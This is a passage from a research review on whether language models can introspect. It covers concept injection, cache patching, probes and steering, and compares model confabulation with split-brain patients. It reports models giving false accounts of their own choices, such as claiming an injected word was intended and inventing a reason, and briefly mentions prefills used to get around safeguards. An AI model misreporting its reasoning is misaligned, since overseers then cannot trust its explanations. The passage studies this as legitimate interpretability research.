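Steering can leave even less evidence. Once an experimenter stops injecting a concept and rebuilds the cache, a full transcript with every trace and instruction would not restore the concept. If the experimenter keeps the original cache, the altered states remain available to later tokens.

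### Restoring the missing record

Cases in which the software has removed the cause from the context are closer to callosotomy than false explanations in general are. The model cannot attend to text that is no longer there, whereas a model that omits a hint still in its context has a path to the hint and may simply not have used it. The removal is an anatomical disconnection, even though the gap is in the text the software supplies and the network is undamaged.

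When a trace is dropped, the gap also lies between the moment the network answers "B" and the moment it explains that answer. The same network had the note and its reasoning available when it answered, whereas P.S.'s left hemisphere never received the snow scene. A developer who has kept the trace can put it back and so restore the original states, but nobody could reconnect P.S.'s hemispheres to ask him again.

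An investigator can ask "Why B?" 50 times with the trace in the context and 50 times without it, repeating the question because sampling varies the replies. If the model mentions the note in 40 replies with the trace and only 5 without it, the deletion accounts for most of the replies that omit the note. Some of those 40 replies may just repeat what the trace contains, and a trace can leave out the real cause, so the investigator still needs separate evidence that the note steered the answer. If the model rarely mentions the note even with the trace restored, something other than the deletion is keeping it out of the explanation.

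## Testing whether an explanation reads the stored states

A model may explain its answer without using the states it computed when it answered, even if the cause of the answer is in its context and it can still access those states. A researcher can test this by changing one of those states, keeping the text the same, and asking for the explanation again. If the explanation changes by more than sampling would account for, it depended on the altered state, because nothing else was different.

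The text has to stay the same because a model can often work out facts about its own states from the words alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a study in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers that received only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models, so the models' success does not show that they had access to those states.

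Concept injection avoids this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained a vector for "bread" by recording a model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average state for other words:

*v* = *h*(bread) − average of *h*(other words)

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The second line injects the vector by adding it to the residual stream at chosen positions in one layer, and *α* sets the strength of the injection.

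### The "bread" experiment

Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether saying it was intentional or an accident. The model normally replied that it was an accident.

He repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector added at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text was identical, but the model accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for having thought of bread. In this example, it then found the reason bizarre and backed away from it. In another, the reason was plausible enough for the model to stand by it.

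Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and prefilled words, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply disowned the word. Injecting the matching concept made the model disown the word less often, with the largest effect slightly over halfway through the network. As a control, he injected a different word's vector to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

When he injected the matching concept after the prefilled word, at the tokens of the question about whether the word was an accident, the injection had no such effect. The concept of bread therefore had to be present at positions before the word, and it was not enough for the model to represent it when answering.

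Lindsey considers whether a model reaches this verdict by working out afresh from the text what it would have said, or by using what it computed earlier. The injection changed the verdict without changing the text, so the verdict must depend on stored states. It is less clear that these states amount to an intention. The vector was injected at the tokens of the sentence, so the model may have treated it as something the sentence suggested, and worked out from that what it would have said.

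### How this compares with the shovel

P.S. accepted the shovel as his own choice, whereas Opus 4.1 usually responded that "bread" was not its choice when nothing in its earlier states matched the word. If P.S.'s speaking hemisphere could have made the same check, he might have answered that he had no record of choosing the shovel.

The reason the model invented is much more like the one P.S. gave. The vector Lindsey injected caused a state about bread that nothing in the text accounted for, and the model made up a story to connect that state to the text. A single reply can therefore contain both a judgement that depends on earlier states and a confabulated reason, so an investigator has to test them separately.

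This explanation is not cut off in the way P.S.'s was, because two of the four conditions fail. The injected state did not steer the act, since Lindsey supplied the word himself. There was also a path from the state to the reply. The model still falsely claimed to have meant the word, but it did so because it read the injected state.

### Replacing the stored states of the request

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B using activation patching, which replaces internal states from one run with those from another. They told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that the beginning of its reply had been prefilled. The model had to answer a question and then say whether its reply had been prefilled.

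The user asked the model to think of a food, and it freely chose pizza. It correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its reply. The researchers then replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from an equally long request to describe haggis, but left the stored states of the reply unchanged. The model then reported that its reply had been prefilled.

They also did the reverse. They prefilled the reply to the open request with "Haggis is", which the model usually detected, and then patched in the stored states of the request to describe haggis. The model stopped reporting the prefill. They tried this with eight kinds of topic:

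| Topic | False report of a prefill induced | Probability of reporting a real prefill after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Food, sport, art form, technology | Yes | Below 0.01 |
| Chemical element | Yes | 0.16 |
| Historical figure, philosopher, invention | Yes | Not reported |

Before patching, the probability of reporting a real prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 for the five topics with a reported figure. Patching in the other direction produced a false report on each topic for at least one choice of when the patch began.

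The patch worked even when the researchers applied it only after the model had finished its answer and was starting to analyse it. The model therefore reads the stored states when it judges the answer, rather than relying on a judgement it formed while writing. The effect also did not pass through the model's representation of how surprising its latest token was.

G. and Lindsey interpret the result as showing that the model compares its reply with an intention stored at the user's tokens. That fits their finding that the topic is set before the model's first word, but the patch can't distinguish an intention from the request itself. For every later token, patching in the stored states of the haggis request is almost the same as changing the user's message. Even an outside reader might suspect tampering after seeing a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about pizza. The "bread"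 experiment is better evidence on this point, because the request never mentioned bread.

Here too, the model's reasons for its verdicts are suspect in their own right. In one transcript without any patching, it decided that someone had prefilled its answer about a colour, citing a phrase that seemed more poetic than its usual tone. It had been instructed to look for changes of style. In the patching experiment, the verdict flipped even though the style of the answer stayed the same.

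### Detecting a concept injected earlier

Lindsey also tested whether models notice an injected concept when there is no odd word to explain. He told Opus 4.1 that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The model detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when he used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have noticed the concept by reading its own output.

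This is a weaker test of access to stored states than the "bread" experiment, because the vector stayed in place while the model replied. The model could have been responding to its current state.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues experimented on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply. They removed it before asking whether the model had detected anything, so any trace of the concept had to come from the key-value cache. They then measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes".

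With a plain question, that probability was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. The researchers then added their document, which contained janus's argument about paths through a transformer and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection but only 0.8 per cent without one. The stored states had also contained a trace of the injection when the researchers asked the plain question, but it had barely changed the probability.

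It is unclear what the document contributed. With the original question and the informative document, balanced accuracy was about 70 per cent. When the researchers asked instead whether some concept seemed particularly salient, it was 68 per cent with no document and 84 per cent with meaningless filler of the same length as the document. The document raised another Qwen model to 88.6 per cent but lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A model's denial under one wording therefore doesn't show that it has no access to the state.

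### A bias toward "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answered "no" to, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

A smaller model failed this check completely. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, which at first seemed to detect them with up to 97.3 per cent accuracy. In that setting, the injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost perfectly correlated across 40 combinations of layer and strength (*r* = 0.999), so none of the apparent accuracy could count as detection.

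Easy factual questions may not be a strict enough control. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers to easy questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, while its answers to questions it often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than its answer to the question about injection.

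Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stranger controls on the much larger Qwen3-235B. In one setting where the model seemed to detect injections well, it also claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it made either of these claims, so it was probably detecting some of them. When they injected at many other layers, however, the model was just as likely to report that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

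### Asking where the change was

A bias toward answering "yes" can't help a model pick the right sentence from a list. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and had the model complete a reply saying which one it was. When they injected the concept at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy. So the model could use information about the change when the question required it, even though it had shown no sign of detection on yes-or-no questions.

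This worked only for injections in early layers. By layer 11, accuracy in the ten-sentence test had fallen to about chance. To find out why, the researchers followed an injection at layer 2 in a five-sentence version. In layer 3, every attention head increased its attention most to the altered sentence. But the right answer took many more layers to form at the position where the model had to reply. Accuracy there was 28 per cent at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 of this 32-layer model leaves too few layers for the same process. This limit follows from stored states being available only at the same layer or higher.

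The 88 per cent figure calls for some caution because a position's vector at layer 2 still mostly encodes the word, so the injection may have resembled a garbled word in the text more than an altered thought. Other models have also done best with later injections. Opus 4.1, for example, detected injected concepts most often when they were added about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

Hahami and colleagues also told the model that one sentence had been altered, so their test did not require it to detect whether anything had changed. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added "none" as a possible answer. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none of them, and scored the first token of the model's answer. With the positions numbered in order, Llama 3.1 8B named the right one in 71.6 per cent of injected trials and correctly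 answered "none" in 70 per cent of the others. With the numbers shuffled, these figures fell to 35.7 and 13.3 per cent, so the model usually reported a change even when nothing had been injected. Even the better scores somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama and two other models. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two router heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to another token, the models most often named that token instead.

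Resetting the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection produced a small-scale functional disconnection. The models tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still supplied the location.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Models detect injections more often than they identify them. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. At the best layer for detection, the model reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time.

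The model's wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. They should have been related to the concept if the model had partly read it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is.

They support this by showing that detection and identification can change separately. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model detected it almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. For injections at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43. This suggests that the continuing injection gradually pushed the model into talking about the concept, rather than the model recognising it.

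Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They gave their model a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the one they had injected. They read its preferred answer from a layer near the end of the network, before the final output. With the most favourable prompt, this answer was correct 99.9 per cent of the time when the injected concept was "programming", but never when it was "bread" or "cats". Information about some concepts therefore survived in the cache. Lederman and Mahowald object that the information could have survived without the model recognising the concept as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

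Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and identifying it in Gemma 3 27B. They describe the detection mechanism in terms of features, which are patterns of activity they found by training a substitute for parts of the network. By default, a group of "gate" features pushes the model to answer "no". Very many other features each respond weakly to certain kinds of disturbance. Together, these features suppress the gates, which lets the model report an injection.

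To test this account, the researchers injected concepts and then reset the most important gate features to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When a prefilled reply made the model guess, it still named the concept in 46.2 per cent of trials, down from 57.7 per cent before the reset. Zou and colleagues object that the substitute may not match the original network exactly. But both studies found components that can keep a model from reporting a change while information about it remains elsewhere in the network.

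Macar and colleagues also found that a model's ability to detect injections depends largely on its training. The version of Gemma that had learned only to continue text claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial may therefore partly reflect a learned tendency to avoid claiming internal states.

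Lederman and Mahowald compare the guess of "apple" with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice something about their own processing and then make up what it was. P.S. did something similar, but he had seen the shovel, while the model's only sign of the injection was internal. The model's report that something happened may therefore be well founded, even though "apple" is a confabulation.

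### Whether detecting something odd is enough

Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments show less than they seem to, because a model may be reacting to anything unusual. They added trials that had no injection but whose prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both distinguished injections from ordinary trials, but they often classified these new trials as injections too. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama did little better than guessing and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

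They conclude that the models may have no dedicated ability to monitor their own states. In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state exceeds a certain size could be very accurate without representing anything about the state as a state. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change still counts as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't simply translate it into words.

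This dispute matters less than it might seem for judging whether an explanation was cut off from its cause. Even a simple rule of that kind depends on the state, so its output is not cut off from the state. A signal that something was odd might be enough for a model to disown a reply, but it is not enough to explain an answer, which also requires information about what the cause was.

### From injected concepts to ordinary explanations

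Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in a situation that never occurred in training. The injected states may be so unusual that the model detects them more easily than ordinary ones, or the model may have no way to interpret them. The cache patching by G. and Lindsey is more natural because the replacement states came from a real request, although they would never normally appear with an answer to a different request.

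The way models are trained is also a reason not to expect too much from these abilities. Most of a model's training rewards it for predicting text by other writers, and it can learn from that text how people talk about their thoughts without examining its own states. Where training does favour looking back at stored states, it may produce attention heads that retrieve only one kind of information. Lindsey suggests that checking for prefilled words could be useful to a model because people often use them to get around its safeguards, but such a check would not help it report how it added two numbers. His results fit this picture of separate, narrow abilities, because the layer that worked best for detecting injected concepts had no effect in the "bread" experiment.

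All of these experiments planted a concept or changed a request. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and then described carrying the one, its description left out the procedure that had produced the answer. Evidence that a model can read a stored topic, or something like an intention, does not show that it can read a procedure.

The tests also asked models whether they had meant a word, whether someone had interfered, or where the interference had occurred. A closer test would ask a model to explain its answer. Suppose a model often gives "green" as its favourite colour, and researchers make that answer more likely by injecting the concept of a garden while the model reads the question. They stop injecting before they ask why it chose "green", and compare these runs with runs in which it gave the same answer without an injection. The text before the explanation is then the same in every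 run. If the model mentions gardens in 30 of 50 explanations after an injection and in 5 of 50 without one, its explanations depend on the state that favoured "green".

The researchers would also have to ask about something unrelated, such as breakfast, in the same runs. If gardens came up as often in those answers as in the explanations, the injected concept would be affecting whatever the model wrote. If the injection did not make gardens come up more often in the explanations, that would show only that this question had not drawn on the stored state. Another wording might draw on it, just as the right document made Qwen far more likely to report an injection that was already in its cache.

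## Information that can be decoded but does not affect the answer

Concept injection starts with a cause that researchers planted. Other studies start with a wrong answer and find that a probe can read the right one from the model's internal states. These cases may resemble that of P.S., whose right hemisphere had registered the snow while his speech gave no sign of it, though information can be present in a network without affecting its answers. To test whether it affects them, researchers train a probe, check what it has learned, and compare its accuracy with the model's. They then change the information inside the network and see whether the answers change.

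### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's states contain the truth of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". They run the model on many true and false statements and record the vector *h* at one position in one layer, often the last token before the answer. They then look for a list of weights *w* and a number *b* that make

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

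come out close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Only *w* and *b* change during this training, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The list *w* is also a direction in the space of internal states, and moving *h* along it raises the probe's estimate that the statement is true.

The vector has thousands of entries, so with a few hundred examples some combination of entries will nearly always separate the two groups by chance. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. They also keep related examples, such as a true statement and its false version, in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the topic.

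### What else a probe can find

The main error in reading these results is to assume that the model uses whatever the probe found. Researchers choose the labels, and training fits the probe to any pattern that predicts them, whether or not the model uses that pattern. Control tasks help show where a probe's success comes from.

One control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it does almost as well on the shuffled labels, it is flexible enough to fit almost any labels, and its score on the real ones is little evidence about the model. Another control is to train the probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its states still depend on the input, so a probe that succeeds on them is using information that was already in the text.

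In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) used both controls on eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models technical drawings written out as lists of shapes and coordinates. One probe classified the relation between two shapes as one of eight options, such as "parallel" or "tangent". Another classified whole drawings as having too few constraints, just enough or too many. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with each option weighted equally.

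The whole-drawing probe scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on the trained models, but it also scored 0.68 or 0.69 on the random copies, so training had added very little. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because the random copies' states contain real information about the drawings. Training made more difference for relations between two shapes, where the probe scored 0.68 to 0.72 on the trained models and 0.48 to 0.55 on the random copies.

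A probe can also rely on a shortcut in the examples. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German to test whether models encode who is supposed to act. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is supposed to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A probe could get this right by detecting the verb "promised", without information about who is supposed to leave. To check for this, they tested each probe on verbs left out of its training. On sentences of the "promised" type, accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points in the six smaller models, but only from 95.8 to 94.4 per cent in Qwen3-14B.

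### Comparing the probe with the answers

Laubrock (*Represented but misread*, 2026) tested whether six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The human texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, and each kind had AI-written counterparts. Laubrock tested each model both as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and after the post-training that turns it into an assistant.

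The measure was *d*′, which depends on how well a score ranks the texts:

*d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and *z* converts it to standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 is chance, and 1.35 means that the ranking is right for 83 per cent of pairs. A negative value means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts. For the models' answers, the score was the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human", so a model that always gave "human" the higher probability could still rank the texts correctly.

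| Texts | Probe, median *d*′ | Answers after post-training, range of *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper articles | 2.66 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

Post-training lowered the answers' *d*′ by 0.34 on average. Larger commercial models also did badly in a pilot test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI chat messages, each identified no more than 14 per cent of their own messages as AI-written.

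These results do not show that the models knew who wrote the texts and failed to say so. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the information was available in the text itself. There was also no single signal of AI authorship to report. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper articles to the chat messages, the probes ranked the messages the wrong way round. Most of the post-trained models' answers about the chats treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, which was misleading for these messages.

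For negated statements, such as the one about Bokaro, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes separated true from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of the base model Apertus had a *d*′ of −0.88, and those of OLMo 2 only 0.80. After the first stage of post-training, *d*′ rose to 4.54 for Apertus, the maximum possible in this test, and to 3.36 for OLMo 2. A probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones wrongly in both base models, as if it detected whether the city and country matched but ignored the negation. The base models may have made the same error in their answers.

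The models that Liang and colleagues tested also gave much worse answers than the probes. When asked for the relation between two shapes, the models scored 0.03 to 0.34, while probes scored 0.68 to 0.73 on the same pairs. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the best model's score only to 0.38.

### Gaps that depend on the question

The way researchers ask a question can also create a gap between what they can decode from a model and what it answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 80 causal questions whose prompts contradicted common sense, for example with a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9 per cent of the time, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

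The evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly coincided with the form of the question, so the probe may have learned the form. They therefore built six kinds of item that separated causation from association and from misleading causal wording. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right on all of these, so the gap disappeared in the test where the probe was most trustworthy.

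The wording of the question also had a large effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 26.3 per cent of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 98.8 per cent of the time when asked to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A". The two questions are not quite equivalent, because the second assumes that one of the directions is correct, but the model could clearly give the direction when the question called for it.

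Much the same happened with Lu and colleagues' sentences. The gap was largest in Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 25 per cent of the "promised" questions correctly, while a probe reached 90.3 per cent but relied heavily on the verb. In Qwen3-14B, where the probe passed the verb test, the model chose the right paraphrase for 58.3 per cent of these sentences, against 100 per cent for the probe. The model got 93.8 per cent right in a version of the choice that averaged over both orders of the options, so most of the shortfall may have come from the format.

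### Changing what the probe found

If a gap survives these checks, the next step is to intervene. Researchers can steer the model by adding the probe's direction to a state, just as they inject a concept, or erase the direction by removing the part of the state that lies along it. If *w* has length 1, erasing gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

Activation patching replaces the whole state, so it can change a model's answer when steering fails to. Suppose a state has only two entries. The first is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, so a probe can read the truth from it perfectly, but the model bases its answer on the second entry alone. Steering changes the first entry, and the answer stays the same no matter how large the change is. Patching replaces both entries, so it can change the answer through the second. A successful patch therefore shows that something in the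 state affects the answer, but it may not be what the probe found.

Lu and colleagues got this combination of results in Qwen3-0.6B. Steering at strengths of up to 5 corrected none of 18 wrong answers. But at layer 26, patching in states from a correct donor sentence fixed wrong answers 37 percentage points more often than patching in states from an incorrect one. The probe had worked best at layer 16, so they conclude that the information is present there but becomes usable only ten layers later. That may be right, but the probe for this model had relied on the verb, and steering would also fail if the probe had found only the verb.

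The interventions by Ding and Zhang are harder to interpret. Steering changed the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. But erasing the same direction removed 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for paired questions with opposite answers, so the direction has some influence on the output. Patching in states from other questions corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. Ding and Zhang patched the last token at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the state is already close to a prediction of the next word, so the patch may have carried over the other question's answer.

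In the experiments on drawings, steering produced the intended answer in at most 7 per cent of cases, which was no better than steering in random directions. Liang and colleagues also report that patching restored a damaged state's effect, but they measured this on the probe's predictions rather than the model's answers, so the result can't show whether the model uses the information.

Laubrock's negated statements are the best example here of information that was present but unused. Pushing the base models' states along the direction that separated true from false negated statements affected their answers no more than pushing along control directions. After post-training, the same kind of push moved the answers towards the correct one. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check, not independent proof. Even when a push fails, the model may still use the information in a form that a single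 direction doesn't capture.

A probe can also find a mixture of patterns that the model uses and patterns that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B when the model was prompted to answer falsely. Erasing the probe's direction changed 18.1 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, so at least part of what the probe had found affected its answers.

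To find out which part, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature *i* has strength *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

*w* · *h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ)

They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 7 features were in the top 50 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed about 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 1 per cent. The features that ranked high only for the probe had a larger effect on the probe's score than the shared ones. Nearly all the changed answers went from "true" to "false", so removing these features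 did not make the model more truthful.

### What a repair shows

Light training or a different prompt often improves the answers. Attention connects the positions of a text to the answer that follows, so in one sense the information already had a path to the answer. The remaining question is whether the model's weights could already carry this information along that path.

A prompt doesn't change a network's weights, so if a new prompt produces better answers, the network could already do what those answers required. Laubrock put 16 labelled examples before each text, and the ranking of the chat messages improved reliably in 8 of 11 tests. But the examples also showed which properties went with which label, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had already formed a complete judgement under the earlier prompt that was not expressed in their answers.

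Fine-tuning is weaker evidence because, as Liang and colleagues point out, it can change the states themselves as well as how later layers use them. They fine-tuned three models on 400 labelled pairs of shapes, and the models' scores rose from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. A conventional learning method that received only the numbers from the drawings reached at most 0.48 with the same 400 pairs, so the models' earlier training evidently helped.

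Laubrock tested this more closely by fine-tuning OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether news texts were by people or AI. With these judgements, the model's answers had a *d*′ of 4.28 on other news texts, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. On the chat messages, *d*′ was −0.58, which is below chance. A probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model made similar mistakes. Its scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences matched the answers less closely. This is good evidence that the training taught the model to use a pattern already in its states, even where that pattern was misleading.

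With negated statements, the repair worked differently in different models. In OLMo 2, Laubrock patched the post-trained model's states at the statement into the base model at layer 12, which produced 82 per cent of the improvement. So the base model's later layers could use the information when it was in the right form, and post-training had mainly put it in that form. In Apertus, patching the states at the statement produced at most 23 per cent of the improvement, while patching those at the positions after it produced 96 per cent by layer 10.

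A repair may let the network use a state it already had, or it may create a new state that the rest of the network can already use. A similar difficulty arises with the split-brain patient B.T., because the remaining strip of callosum may have taken on new functions in the years between surgery and testing.

### Why unused information is not a hidden cause

The second of the four conditions for a cut-off explanation is that the information affects behavior. P.S.'s case meets it, since his right hemisphere registered the snow scene and chose the shovel because of it. Information that does not affect a model's answer fails this condition, however accurately a probe can read it. If P.S.'s left hand had picked a card at random, his right hemisphere would still have registered the snow scene, but "I saw snow" would have been a false explanation of the choice.

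Suppose the base version of Apertus answers "False" to the true statement that Bokaro is not in China, and someone asks why. A probe can decode from the model's states that the statement is true, but that information did not produce the answer, so an explanation can leave it out without missing the cause. The answer may have come from the mismatch between Bokaro and China, although Laubrock did not test this statement by statement. If the mismatch did produce the answer, the explanation should mention it. Whether models report information that did affect their answers is a separate question.

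A model may also use information for one answer but not for another. The Qwen model that failed a yes-or-no question about causes could get the causal direction right when it had to choose between two arrows. An investigator therefore has to measure how an intervention affects the answer being explained, because a result from a differently worded question may not apply to it.

### Zhang's "computational split-brain syndrome"

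*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) uses the term "computational split-brain syndrome" for a different gap, between explaining a procedure and carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and gave the difference as 0.21, and GPT-4o also got the comparison wrong, yet both correctly described how to compare decimals. Zhang argues that language models develop separate pathways for the two tasks. He attributes this separation to the transformer's design and to training it to predict the next token, so on this account it should persist in larger models.

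The examples show that a model can state a rule and then break it, but not that it is unable to follow the rule. When Claude Sonnet 4 explained the method, it used these same two numbers as its worked example and correctly concluded that 9.9 was larger.

The evidence for separate pathways comes from another model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems as instructions, as equations and as short stories, and found that the model's vectors for the instructions were separated from those for the other two. But the instructions also used different words and sentence forms, which would be enough to separate the vectors. Distance between vectors also does not show that information cannot pass between them. A better test would be to patch states from a correct explanation into a run where the model is about to compare the numbers wrongly.

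The label therefore implies a disconnection that this evidence doesn't establish. The models also failed in the opposite way to P.S., who chose a fitting card and then gave a wrong reason, whereas they described the method correctly and then got the comparison wrong. The evidence doesn't show that the rule was active in the model's states when it made the mistake. A model's weights may let it state the rule in reply to one prompt even if it computes nothing about the rule in reply to another. If the rule was active but had no effect, the second condition fails, as it does for other unused information.

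Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current models. Zhang also cites a proof that the intermediate steps in a reasoning trace let a transformer solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass, but regards them as a workaround. These steps can nevertheless change the role of an explanation. If a model first writes that 9.9 is the same as 9.90 and then uses that line to compare the numbers, its statement of the method helps produce the answer.

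## Information that guides behaviour but is missing from the model's report

P.S.'s right hemisphere used the snow scene to choose the shovel, but his spoken explanation left out the snow. The nearest internal counterpart in a language model would be a state that affects the model's behaviour but is missing from its account of that behaviour. Several recent experiments come close to this. How much the omission resembles P.S.'s depends on whether the model reports the state when asked a different question or after some training.

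### States that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's internal states that the model could readily put into words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change. If the vector at one position changes slightly in layer *k*, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last layer's vectors at that position and at later ones. For very small changes the shift is proportional to the change, so a matrix of derivatives can describe it. The researchers averaged these matrices over many positions in 1,000 passages of text:

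*J*ᵏ = average of ∂*h*ⱼᴸ / ∂*h*ᵢᵏ over all passages and all positions *j* ≥ *i*

Combining *J*ᵏ with the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at that point or later. A state might lead to "spider" in one passage only because of something peculiar to that passage, and the averaging removes most such effects.

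In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that a small number of these directions can add up to "J-space". The J-space part of the model's states never accounted for more than 10 per cent of their variation.

The J-space also holds reasoning steps that the model never writes down. The direction for "spider" is active while the model works out that "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" should end with "8". When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time. An unspoken step, such as Texas in the question about Dallas, may therefore already be in a form that the model could report.

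### Splitting a concept into two parts

To test whether reports depend on the J-space part in particular, the researchers made concept vectors using Lindsey's method for "bread" and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance.

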